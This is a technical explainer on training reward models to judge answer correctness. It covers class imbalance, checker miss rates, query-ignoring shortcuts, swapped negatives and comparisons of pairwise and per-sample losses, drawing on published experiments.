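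In the paper's test set, 87.86% of sentences are correct, so a program that called every sentence correct would have an accuracy of 87.86%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would be 0.935 on the correct class, which is higher than that of any of the five reward models tested, the best of which reached 0.929. Its F1 score on the incorrect class would be zero.

Ma and colleagues therefore focus on two other measures, the F1 score on incorrect sentences and how often the model identifies the worst of about four answers to a query.

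| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, trained on whole answers | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Process model, trained on sentence labels | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Model that also judges support from the documents and explains its verdict | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

The outcome model gives every sentence the score of the whole answer, so it can't tell sentences within an answer apart. This puts it at a disadvantage on the first measure. Even the best model is poor at finding errors. Choosing at random would identify a single worst answer among four 25% of the time.

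Reinforcement learning improved the reward model on both measures only when Ma and colleagues added a reward for recognising an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one. When they simply rewarded correct verdicts, the model got worse on both. They suggest that it overfitted to a narrow reward on a task that leaves little room for exploration. They think the extra reward helps because it keeps the model from favouring the majority class.

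#### Weighting the rarer class

With cross-entropy, the usual counterpart of that extra reward is a weight w on incorrect examples:

L = −[c log p + w(1 − c) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the true probability that an answer is correct is q. The effect of the weight follows in three steps.

1. The expected loss is −[q log p + w(1 − q) log(1 − p)].
2. Its derivative with respect to p is zero when q/p = w(1 − q)/(1 − p).
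3. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (1/w) × q/(1 − q).

The learned odds are the true odds divided by w, so the learned score is the true logit minus ln w. Adding ln w to every score restores the probabilities. Repeating each incorrect example w times has the same effect on the expected loss as multiplying its loss by w.

To balance a dataset that is 86.86% correct, w has to be about 6.6. An answer with a true probability of 0.95 has odds of 19, which the weight reduces to 2.9, so the model outputs 0.74. Adding ln w, which is 1.89, to the score brings the output back to 0.95. Without this correction, a threshold of 0.5 would reject every answer with a true probability below about 0.87.

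Unlike balancing within each query, weighting all incorrect examples by w subtracts the same constant from every score, so the order of all answers stays the same, even across queries. In theory, an engineer could leave out the weight and raise the threshold to 0.87 instead. The weight can matter in practice because it makes a model of limited capacity fit the incorrect examples more closely and the correct ones less closely. If the network has memorised its training labels, the shift may differ from ln w, so it's safer to estimate the shift from labelled answers kept out of training.

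Pairwise training needs no such correction, but imbalance reduces the number of usable pairs.

#### When the pass rate changes after training

The same kind of correction works when the overall pass rate changes from π₀ in training to π₁ in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct are the odds before reading it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the strength of the evidence in its text. If only the first factor changes, the new score is

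s + ln[π₁/(1 − π₁)] − ln[π₀/(1 − π₀)]

For example, if the pass rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, every score falls by 1.39, and an answer that had a probability of 0.90 now has 0.69.

The formula assumes that correct and incorrect answers each still look like those in training. A stronger generator may break this assumption by making fewer but subtler mistakes. The correction is also wrong if the pass rate fell because users ask harder queries and the model already gives answers to those queries lower probabilities. Suppose the model was trained on equal numbers of queries like A and B, with an overall pass rate of 0.5, and is then used on three queries like B for every one like A. The pass rate falls to 0.375, but the model already scores answers to queries like B lower, so lowering all the scores would count the difficulty twice.

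### Correct answers that the checker marks wrong

Queries with many correct answers also make labelling harder, because a reference list may not contain them all. Suppose a checker marks a share m of correct answers as wrong and never accepts an incorrect one. An answer with a true probability p of being correct then gets the label 1 with probability (1 − m)p, and this is what the per-sample loss teaches the model to predict. With m = 0.3:

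| True probability | Learned probability | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.665 | −2.26 |

No answer's learned probability can exceed 0.7, so a system that accepts only answers above 0.8 would reject everything. If m is known, dividing the learned probability by 1 − m fixes this. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't, because the logit changes by a different amount at each probability level.

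The reward model still ranks answers in the correct order if the checker's miss rate m is the same for all of them. But checkers tend to miss unusual wordings more often. Suppose a checker misses 5% of correct answers written in digits and 60% of those written in words. An answer in words with a true probability of 0.95 then has a learned probability of 0.38, while an answer in digits with a true probability of only 0.60 has a learned probability of 0.57. The model ranks the answer in digits higher because the checker recognizes that format more reliably, even though the answer is less likely to be correct.

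Pairwise training on the same labels has the same problem. If the reference list for query A contains only 11, two of the three resulting pairs rank 11 above another correct answer, and the valid pairs that rank 13 and 17 above 15 are lost.

#### How often it happens

The VerifyBench results put limits on m, although Yan and colleagues report only overall accuracy. For each type of answer, their ordinary test set has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If a checker's accuracy is A, it can have recognised at most a share 2A of the correct answers, and its errors can cover at most a share 2(1 − A) of them. This gives the following ranges:

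| Answer type | Accuracy of math-verify | Correct answers missed by math-verify | Accuracy of GPT-4o | Correct answers missed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 83.6% | 0 to 33% | 94.8% | 0 to 10% |
| Expressions | 72.0% | 0 to 56% | 90.2% | 0 to 20% |
| Multiple choice | 19.4% | 61 to 100% | 96.8% | 0 to 6% |
| Free text | 8.6% | 83 to 100% | 90.8% | 0 to 18% |

A checker that rejected every answer would be 50% accurate, so the two lowest figures probably include many answers that math-verify couldn't parse and that the test counted as errors whatever their label. If this also explains the errors on numbers, those errors would fall about equally on correct and incorrect answers, and m would be about 16%. A rate of 0.3 is therefore plausible for expressions, and a rule-based checker of this kind is close to useless for free text.

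Grading models make fewer errors, but many of these are incorrect answers marked as correct. While building their harder test set, Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models tended to make this error. If a grader rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of incorrect ones, the learned probability becomes f + (1 − m − f)p instead of p. This still rises with p if m + f is below 1 and both rates are the same for all answers. For GPT-4o on free text, m + f is about 0.18, so the learned probabilities would cover about 82% of the range from 0 to 1.

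Some developers combine several checks. For the math part of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues found that exact matching failed on rounding, units and long answers, and that a small grading model also made mistakes, so they checked every item by hand. For factual questions, they kept only the items on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed, which removed about 30%. Ma and colleagues had one annotator judge whether the supporting documents backed each sentence and another, who could search the web, judge whether it was true. Checking only against the documents would have marked true but unsupported sentences as wrong.

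When checking every answer by hand is too expensive, a small audit can estimate m. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of the answers, all of them correct, and graders find that 20% of a random sample of the rejected answers are also correct. Then about 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 52%, of all answers are correct, and the checker has missed 12/52 of them, so m is about 0.23. Repeating the audit for each answer format shows whether m is similar enough across formats to trust the ranking.

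## When an answer is correct for one query and wrong for another

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can ignore the query. Suppose query A asks for a prime between 10 and 20, and query B asks for a prime between 20 and 30. The answer 13 is correct for A and wrong for B, but a model that judges by the answer alone has to give it the same probability both times. The average loss is lowest when that probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each query.

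### Scoring how correct an answer looks

Such a model can classify the other six answers correctly, because 11, 17 and 23 appear in the data only with the label 1, and 15, 21 and 27 only with the label 0. Its loss on these six can approach zero, which brings the average over the eight answers down to 2 × 0.693 / 8, or 0.17. A model that takes the opposite shortcut and uses only the pass rates can't get its average loss below 0.56.

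Within-query accuracy doesn't expose the problem. For query A, 13 scores above 15, and for query B it scores below 23, so the model orders every pair correctly and best-of-N succeeds on both queries. But best-of-N fails when the generator answers query B with 11, because the model gives 11 a probability near 1 for any query.

An answer that appears only with the label 1 gives the model no training signal to use the query. For 11, the gradient is p − 1, so every update raises the score. The network can raise it by recognising that 11 is prime or by also checking that 11 lies between 10 and 20, and the loss is the same either way. The benefit of reading the query is the lowest possible loss using the answer alone minus the lowest possible loss using both the answer and the query. This difference, called the conditional mutual information between the label and the query given the answer, is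 zero for 11 and 0.69 for 13.

Pairwise training doesn't remove this shortcut, because subtracting one score from another cancels a query offset but not the part of the score that depends only on the answer. Suppose the model always gives 23 a score of 10, gives 11, 13 and 17 a score of 5, and gives 15, 21 and 27 a score of 0. All six pairs are then in the right order with a gap of at least 5, so the pairwise loss is below 0.01. In this small example, the per-sample loss does more to make the model use the query, because 13 appears with both labels.

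*RRM* (2024) similarly argues that if 80% of the winning responses in preference data are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Ordinary training cannot always distinguish preferences caused by length from those merely correlated with it.

### Wrong answers to the same query

Negative examples are usually the generator's own wrong answers to the query. These are the mistakes that the reward model will have to score in best-of-N, but collecting them requires both sampling and checking answers.

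The reward model needs the query to reject a wrong answer only when that answer would be correct for a different query. If a generator answers query B with 13, the answer is prime but outside the requested range, so the reward model must read the range to reject it. It can reject 15, 21 and 27 without reading the range, because they aren't prime. A training set full of arithmetic slips may therefore teach the reward model little beyond how to detect them.

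### Swapped answers

A program can also make negatives by moving answers between queries. It takes a correct answer to one query, such as 17 for query A, attaches it to query B, and labels the new pair 0. Now 17 appears once with each label, so the best prediction from the answer alone is 0.5, as it was for 13. Moving an incorrect answer such as 15 doesn't have this effect, because its label is 0 in both places.

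A thousand queries with one correct answer each give 999,000 swapped answers, without any new text from the generator. But most random swaps are too easy. If the program attaches a solution about cable subscriptions to a query about primes, the model can reject it from the difference in topic alone. Once the model gives such examples a probability of 0.02, their gradient with respect to the logit is also 0.02, so training on them changes almost nothing more. Meanwhile, the model may still give 17 a probability of 0.9 under query B.

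Swapping between similar queries makes the negatives harder, but similar queries are also more likely to share correct answers. Suppose every query asks for a two-digit number with some property, and the swapped answers are spread evenly over the 90 two-digit numbers:

| Query | Correct answers | Chance that a swapped answer is correct | Chance of at least one among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prime between 20 and 30 | 2 | 2.2% | 20% |
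| A prime between 10 and 20 | 4 | 4.4% | 37% |
| Any two-digit prime | 21 | 23% | 93% |
| Any odd two-digit number | 45 | 50% | 99.9% |

If the program labels all swapped answers 0 without checking them, it teaches the model that some correct answers are wrong. Suppose 17 appears three times as a sampled answer to "any two-digit prime", with the label 1, and once as a swapped answer, with the label 0. The average loss over these four examples is lowest when the model gives 17 a 0.75 probability of being correct. Running the checker on swapped answers avoids this and turns the accidentally correct ones into positive examples. This works well for primes, but a checker with an incomplete reference list will still label some correct answers 0, and using human graders would cancel the savings from swapping.

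### How each loss uses a swapped answer

The per-sample loss treats a swapped answer as one more triple of query, answer and label, so a swap can be added to any query, including one whose sampled answers are all wrong. Correctly labelled swaps can change the best probability for an input only when the text doesn't settle whether the answer is correct. For example, if a certain kind of sampled answer is correct in 70 cases out of 100, and the program adds 40 wrong swapped answers that the model can't distinguish from them, the best prediction falls from 0.70 to 70/140, or 0.50. An engineer who needs calibrated probabilities should therefore check them on sampled answers without swaps.

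The pairwise loss must pair a swapped answer with a correct answer to the same query, so it can't use swaps for queries whose sampled answers are all wrong. Swaps do let it use queries whose sampled answers are all correct, which make up most of the queries without a pair when the pass rate is high.

Pairwise training needs swaps in both directions. If the data contain only the pair in which 23 beats 17 under query B, a model can learn that 23 is better regardless of the query. Adding the reverse pair, in which 17 beats 23 under query A, prevents this. A model that ignores the query then has a score gap of d in one pair and −d in the other, and its average loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is 0.69. The model can reduce the loss further only by using the query.

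### Ranking continuations of web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models entirely on swaps in both directions, with no correctness labels or human preferences. They joined math pages from the web into one long stream and cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of a passage act as the query and the other 1,024 as the answer. In a batch of B passages, the model scores every beginning with every continuation. For beginning i, the loss is

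Lᵢ = −(1/(B − 1)) Σⱼ log σ(s(xᵢ, yᵢ) − s(xᵢ, yⱼ))

where the sum runs over the other B − 1 continuations. A batch of 32 gives 992 comparisons. Each continuation wins once against every other continuation and loses once to it, so a model that ignores the beginnings can't get its loss below 0.69. The loss rewards fit to the preceding text, which is different from correctness. A web page with a faulty proof also supplies a winning continuation.

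The table shows the largest improvement, in percentage points, that Llama-3.2-3B reached during training on 11 million tokens. The baseline is the same model with an untrained scalar head.

| Batch size | RewardBench 2, math | RewardBench 2, safety | RewardBench 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.7 |

Five untrained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model averaged about 26%, barely above guessing on questions with four answers, and the trained model reached 36.2%. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0%, far below the 84.1% of the best model in the 2025 results.

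A comparison by Fan and colleagues is directly relevant to how hard swapped answers should be. When they cut the text only at sentence boundaries, the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They explain that this method discarded many passages and filled the batches with text from unrelated pages. The ordinary cut often put neighbouring passages from one page into the same batch, so the wrong continuations were on the right topic. But the two methods also differ in where the continuation begins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of topic.

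Fan and colleagues added a small penalty on the squares of all scores, because the pairwise loss doesn't change when the scores of all answers to a query shift by the same amount. Without the penalty, best-of-N results on GSM8K got worse as N grew and eventually fell below those of picking an answer at random. A shared shift can't cause this, because it doesn't change which answer scores highest. The penalty therefore probably helps by limiting extreme scores, as Fan and colleagues suggest.

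The web text contributed little in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on competition math with the trained Qwen model as the reward, and to 39.9% with the same Qwen model and an untrained head.

### Removing or replacing the query

One way to test directly whether a reward model uses the query is to change the query and keep the answers fixed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with four released models that score math solutions. They removed the question, swapped it for another from the dataset, or replaced its numbers with random ones. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution was correct for the original question, averaged over four math test sets.

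| Reward model | N | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Skywork-o1, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork-o1, 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |

Without the question, the Llama outcome model keeps 7.4 points of its 10.4-point gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent and depend little on understanding the problem. However, a written solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, and many wrong solutions contain an error visible without the problem, so even a perfect judge would keep much of its gain without the question.

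When the questions are swapped, all N solutions are wrong for the question the model is given. A perfect correctness model would give them all low scores in no useful order, so its choice would be about as good as a random one. The two Llama models did about as well as random choice, which shows that the question strongly affects their scores. The smaller Skywork model kept about half of its 2.1-point gain, which suggests that it partly ignores a question that doesn't match the solution, though a one-point difference is weak evidence.

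Changes in the scores are another sign of this. A correct solution's score should fall close to zero whether its question is swapped for an unrelated one or only has its numbers changed. In Xu and colleagues' tests of the smaller Skywork model, changing the numbers altered the scores most, followed by swapping the question and then removing it. The model seems to compare numbers closely when the question resembles the solution, but to give too little weight to a complete mismatch.

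### Switching between two queries

A more informative test uses two queries and two answers, with each answer correct for only one query. For 17 and 23, the useful quantity is

D = [s(A, 17) − s(A, 23)] − [s(B, 17) − s(B, 23)]

An offset that depends only on the query cancels within each bracket, and a preference for one answer regardless of the query cancels between the brackets. This leaves only the part of the score that depends on the combination of query and answer.

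| | s(A, 17) | s(A, 23) | s(B, 17) | s(B, 23) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 10 |

Model 1 scores answers to query A higher than answers to query B, but it ranks 23 first for both queries. This ranking is correct for B and wrong for A. Any model that ranks the answers the same way for both queries gets one ranking right and the other wrong, so it gets no credit on a test that requires both to be right.

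Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, applied this kind of test to a reward for quoting evidence from long documents. The reward is

r = 1 − L(quote | query, document) / L(quote)

where L is a fixed language model's average log loss per token. It is high when the query and document make the quoted passage much easier to predict. Yu and colleagues put two facts containing random identifiers into a document and kept the quotations of both facts fixed. When they switched the query from one fact to the other, the ranking reversed in every case. It also did so after they exchanged the positions of the facts.

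The result shows that a score can rank two candidates according to the query even when both are equally unusual as text. It doesn't show how a trained correctness reward model would perform, because this reward comes from a frozen language model and the facts are artificial. Yu and colleagues also note that irrelevant quotations can receive positive rewards, so a positive score doesn't mean that a quotation is relevant evidence, even when the ranking is correct.

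### When the query doesn't settle the answer

Some queries leave out a fact that determines which answer is correct. Suppose users ask which side of the road to drive on without naming the country, and 60% of them are in countries where people drive on the right. The answer "right" is then labeled 1 in 60% of its training cases, and "left" in 40%. The per-sample loss therefore teaches the model to give "right" a probability of 0.6 and "left" a probability of 0.4.

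Those probabilities are correct averages over the users, but for each user one answer is certainly correct. If a system accepts only answers scored above 0.8, it rejects both. Best-of-N always picks "right", which is wrong for 40% of users. If the system is later used where 90% of people drive on the left, the averages are wrong too.

Pairwise training also averages over the missing fact. The answer "right" wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Per-sample training gives a gap of 0.81 because the two labels aren't independent. Neither score can show which country the user is in. An answer that covers both cases, such as "on the left in Britain and on the right in France", is correct for every user in those two countries, and a model can learn to score it highly if the labeller accepts it.

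### Stating the context

The simplest remedy is to include the missing fact in the query. If the query names the country, "left" is labeled 1 for Britain and 0 for France, so the model must also use the country to fit the labels.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate two sources of error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers in the user's context c, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate. If the model assumes context ĉ instead, then

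|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right-hand side is the model's error when the query states the context. The second is the change in its estimate when the context is missing and the model scores the answers for the wrong one. Suppose "left" is better than "right" by 4 in Britain. The model estimates 3 if the query says the user is in Britain, but without that information it scores the answers as if the user were in France and estimates −3. The terms are 1 and 6, so naming the country in the query would remove 6 of the 7 points of error.

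To measure how well models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, and a different response is better in each context. Each context is either a one-sentence criterion or a short scenario.

| Model | Accuracy without context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
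| The same model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The trained model had an advantage because its training examples came from the same process as the test. But it also did better on a different kind of test, in which the context specified a nonsensical response and a random rating. The original Mistral model's choices matched the ordinary preference on 80.8% of the pairs in one dataset, so the instruction had little effect. After training on reversals, the figure was 54.2%, close to the ideal 50%. When the context specified bad responses, the match should have been low, but the trained model's choices matched the ordinary preference on 51.8% of pairs in another dataset. Pitis and colleagues used preference labels, but correctness labels can be reversed in the same way.

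### Documents and reference answers as input

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and a language model answers from them. The documents count as part of the query here, because one set can fully support an answer that has no support in another. Refusing to answer is correct only when the documents lack the information.

Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, trained reward models of 7 to 24 billion parameters on 4,000 preference pairs with the documents included. They used the Bradley-Terry loss, so their results concern the input, not the choice of loss. On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of judgments that depend on documents, these models chose the better answer 70 to 75% of the time. Models trained without the documents did so 52 to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the documents, because when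 Coman and colleagues left them out, they also dropped factual accuracy as a criterion for choosing the pairs.

The benchmark's questions about refusals show the answer-only shortcut clearly:

| Reward model | Correct when the documents contain the answer | Correct when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Skywork-v0.2, 8B | 92.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-Skywork-v0.2, 27B | 88.8% | 23.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-RAGferee, 12B | 92.0% | 82.8% |
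| Mistral-Small-RAGferee, 24B | 92.4% | 81.6% |

A model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, trained on general preferences, comes close to these scores.

Removing the documents can also show that a benchmark is weak. On RAG-RewardBench, four general reward models lost only about 3 to 5 points when the documents were removed. The RAGferee models did worse than the general models with the documents, and improved by 3 to 8 points without them. Coman and colleagues suggest that the documents in this benchmark are often irrelevant or unhelpful. Alternatively, their models may have learned to rely on documents even when the documents are poor.

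Including a reference answer in the input can settle an open query more directly. If the reference is "left", the model no longer has to infer the country. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* takes this approach for exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics. A 72-billion-parameter model judged 160,000 answers to 40,000 questions, each against its reference, and a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the resulting labels. Each training example has one question, one reference, one answer and one label, so it suits the per-sample loss.

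They argue that judging with a good reference is easier than judging without one and therefore needs less specialised training data. In support, they report that the 72-billion-parameter judge and GPT-4o agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86 for math and 0.88 for the other subjects. The two judges could still share the same errors. A model can also learn to compare the answer with the reference and neglect the question, and it will then reject correct answers that differ from the reference.

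## Experiments that compare the two objectives

To isolate the effect of the loss, an experiment has to train the same network twice on the same labelled answers, changing only the loss, and give both models the same test. Two experiments from 2024 come close. Both used preference pairs, so a label of 1 meant that a person or another model preferred the answer, not that the answer was correct.

### Winners and losers as separate examples

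Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, split each preference pair into two training examples, labeling the preferred answer 1 and the other 0. They then train a classifier on these labels with binary cross-entropy, ignoring which answers were paired, and use its logit as the score.

They argue that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model doesn't have to predict preference probabilities accurately, as the Bradley-Terry model tries to do. It only has to rank answers as the true reward would, a property they call order consistency. A classifier's error rates limit how often it can get the order wrong:

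1. Treat a score above 0 as a prediction that the answer won its comparison, and a score below 0 as a prediction that it lost.
2. If both predictions for a pair are right, the winner's score is positive and the loser's is negative, so the order is right.
3. The order can therefore be wrong only if at least one prediction is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the error rates on winners and losers.

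A classifier that is wrong about 10% of winners and 15% of losers misorders at most 25% of the pairs. (Sun and colleagues state the inequality with rates of agreement instead of rates of error. That version is true but sets no useful limit.) The same reasoning applies to pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

The bound can be very loose. A model that scores every winner 5 and every loser 4 misclassifies all the losers, yet it orders every pair correctly. The bound therefore shows that a good classifier is a good ranker, but not that classification is the best way to train a ranker. Even a low rate of misordered pairs doesn't guarantee good selection from many answers. If each of 499 wrong answers had an independent 1% chance of outscoring the only correct one, best-of-500 would fail more than 99% of the time.

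Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for noisy labels. For example, if the annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time, however close the two answers are, and the model agrees with them on 99.75% of pairs, the theorem guarantees that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly. Adding the two error rates gives a stronger guarantee of 97%. Neither guarantee is very informative about their experiments, in which up to 38% of the labels were wrong.

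#### The 12,000 runs

Six language models generated the answers: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on answers by GPT-4. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, each with about 42,000 training prompts. Existing reward models supplied a "true" reward for every answer. A simulated annotator then preferred the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in true reward and β is the annotator's skill. Most wrong labels therefore came from pairs of similar quality. As β rose from 0.5 to 10, the share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 5%.

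The reward models took frozen hidden states from Gemma 2B as input. Sun and colleagues trained two identical small three-layer networks, one with the pairwise loss and one with the per-sample loss. They also trained LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, with the per-sample loss. For each of about 2,300 test prompts, each reward model chose one of 500 answers. Sun and colleagues then used the true reward to measure the improvement over the generator alone. They did over 12,000 runs, covering all the combinations of generator, dataset, noise level, training-set size and random seed.

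At the default skill level, β = 1, 28% of the harmlessness labels and 30% of the helpfulness labels were wrong. The classifiers did better than the pairwise model in this setting, with training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. Their performance also fell less as the labels got noisier. When fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, the pairwise model did better.

The two small networks shared their inputs, layers and training settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. The comparison with LightGBM also changes the learning method. However, the shared settings may have suited one loss better than the other, and a small network trained on frozen hidden states may behave differently from a language model trained as a whole.

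#### Why the result may not carry over to correctness labels

Every preference pair contributes one label of 1 and one of 0, so the labels for each query are balanced, and a model can't lower its loss by learning which queries are easy. The experiments by Sun and colleagues therefore didn't test the main difficulty with the per-sample loss.

The experiments also removed the main advantages of binary cross-entropy. When two excellent answers are compared, one of them still gets the label 0. The classifier's score reflects an answer's chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, and no threshold on that score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The data also contains no queries whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, which the per-sample loss could otherwise have used for training.

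The 10% crossover may not apply to checkers, because their noise is also different. Checkers tend to make mistakes on unusual formats, whereas the simulated annotators made them on close comparisons. So the pairwise loss may not do better with a program that compares integers on GSM8K, even though such a program should make few enough mistakes to fall in the range where that loss did better.

### Pairs from different queries

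Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare answers to different prompts, which improved the reward models. They attribute the improvement to these comparisons being easier. Two answers from one generator to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so the annotator often prefers the worse one. If the rewards for a prompt's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an annotator with β = 1 labels about 67% of pairs correctly. If the variance is ten times larger, it labels 84% correctly.

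An experiment tested this explanation by ranking ten answers to each prompt and pairing the two in the middle. Training on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When the pair consisted of the best and worst answers, comparisons across prompts made little difference.

Correctness labels make such pairs easy to build, because a program can pair any correct answer with any incorrect answer to another query, such as 11 under query A with 21 under query B. The earlier derivation linking correctness to the Bradley-Terry model assumed only that the two labels are independent, so it also applies across queries, and the best score gap is again the difference between the two logits. With enough of these pairs, all queries share one unknown constant instead of each having its own offset. Queries whose answers are all correct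 also become usable.

However, pairwise training can then reward a model for learning query difficulty. In nine of the ten correct-incorrect pairs across queries A and B, the correct answer belongs to A, so a model gets those nine right by scoring every answer to A above every answer to B. The pairwise loss avoids this only when both answers in each pair belong to the same query.

Cross-query pairs of this kind wouldn't reproduce the benefit that Sun and colleagues found, because a correctness label doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with. The pairs would mainly help put scores for different queries on the same scale.

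### Eight losses on the same preference data

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight losses by training a whole language model, Gemma-2-27B, on about 80,000 preference pairs and measuring its accuracy on RewardBench. Seven of the losses depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The eighth is the per-sample loss, with the label 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. The table shows four of the eight.

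| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Hinge loss on the gap | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Squared error on the gap | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Per-sample cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The per-sample loss had the lowest average score of the eight losses, 6.2 points below Bradley-Terry. Most of this difference comes from the Chat category, where the per-sample loss scored 20.9 points lower. The difference averages only 1.2 points over the other three categories, and the per-sample loss had the highest Safety score of the eight.

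Differences in what the labels mean may explain this pattern. In the safety data, the preferred response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies, so the label is close to an absolute judgment. In chat, both answers may be acceptable, but the per-sample loss still pushes the rejected one towards a probability of 0. Some of the math pairs have the same problem. They consist of the highest and lowest scoring of five answers, as scored by another reward model, so on an easy question the rejected answer may well be correct. The Skywork researchers did not test this explanation and left the reasons for the differences between losses to future work.

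The experiment used the same model and data for both losses, but the researchers reported only one result for each. They also retrained their model after removing about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmark, which raised the Reasoning score by 2.0 points and lowered Chat Hard by 1.5. The 1.6-point difference between the two losses on Reasoning is about as large as these changes, so it means little, but the difference on Chat is much larger.

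Although the two experiments favour different losses, they don't necessarily conflict. Sun and colleagues found that pairwise training did better when the labels were clean, and the Skywork data had been carefully filtered. But nobody measured the error rate of those labels, and the experiments also used different tests and trained networks of different sizes.

A test on correctness labels has to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the number of usable queries. It would train one model on correct-incorrect pairs, a second on the same answers with the per-sample loss, and a third with the per-sample loss on all answers, including those to queries that are always or never solved. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of the loss if each query had the same weight in both. Comparing the second and third would show the value of the extra queries. Lee and colleagues' search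 experiment used math problems, but it compared the pairwise loss with squared error, and the differences were small.

### Models that read two answers together

Experiments with pairwise judges often favour comparing answers over grading them one at a time. These results say little about the pairwise loss, because the model reads different text. The training target can also be the correctness of each answer, even when the model reads two at once:

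| Model | Answers read together | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with per-sample loss | one | whether the answer is correct |
| Reward model with pairwise loss | one | which of two answers is correct |
| PairJudge RM and V1's pair version | two | whether each answer is correct |
| Judge that picks a winner | two | which of two answers is better |

*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read a math problem and two solutions, write out its reasoning, and label each solution correct or incorrect. To choose among many solutions, the method uses a knockout tournament. If only one solution in a match is labeled correct, it advances. If both are, one advances at random, and if neither is, both are eliminated. The tournament doesn't pair solutions that have the same final answer.

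The training data came from tournaments on math problems for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had produced both correct and incorrect solutions. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 2.2 million judgments, of which 1.3 million were right about both solutions. After removing badly formatted judgments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 432,000 of them.

The tests of the tournament used solutions from three language models, with 16, 32 or 64 solutions per problem. The tournament's average accuracy on MATH-500 was 73.0%, compared with 69.4% for a majority vote and 66.1% for the best outcome reward model. On the harder Olympiad Bench, the figures were 33.9%, 32.8% and 30.0%. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of judging solutions in pairs, because the reward models were mostly existing ones with different training data. The tournament also favours common answers, because an answer that appears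 in more solutions has more chances to win. The reward models were used to pick the highest-scoring solution, without this advantage.

A second, more closely controlled comparison used a judge of single solutions and a judge of pairs, both trained on the same questions with the same computing budget. Both judges wrote out their reasoning. The single judge's accuracy was 67.7% on MATH-500 and 56.9% on Olympiad Bench, compared with 70.4% and 64.2% for the pair judge. But every test pair contained two different final answers, so at least one solution had to be wrong. This disagreement was visible in the pair judge's input but not in the single judge's.

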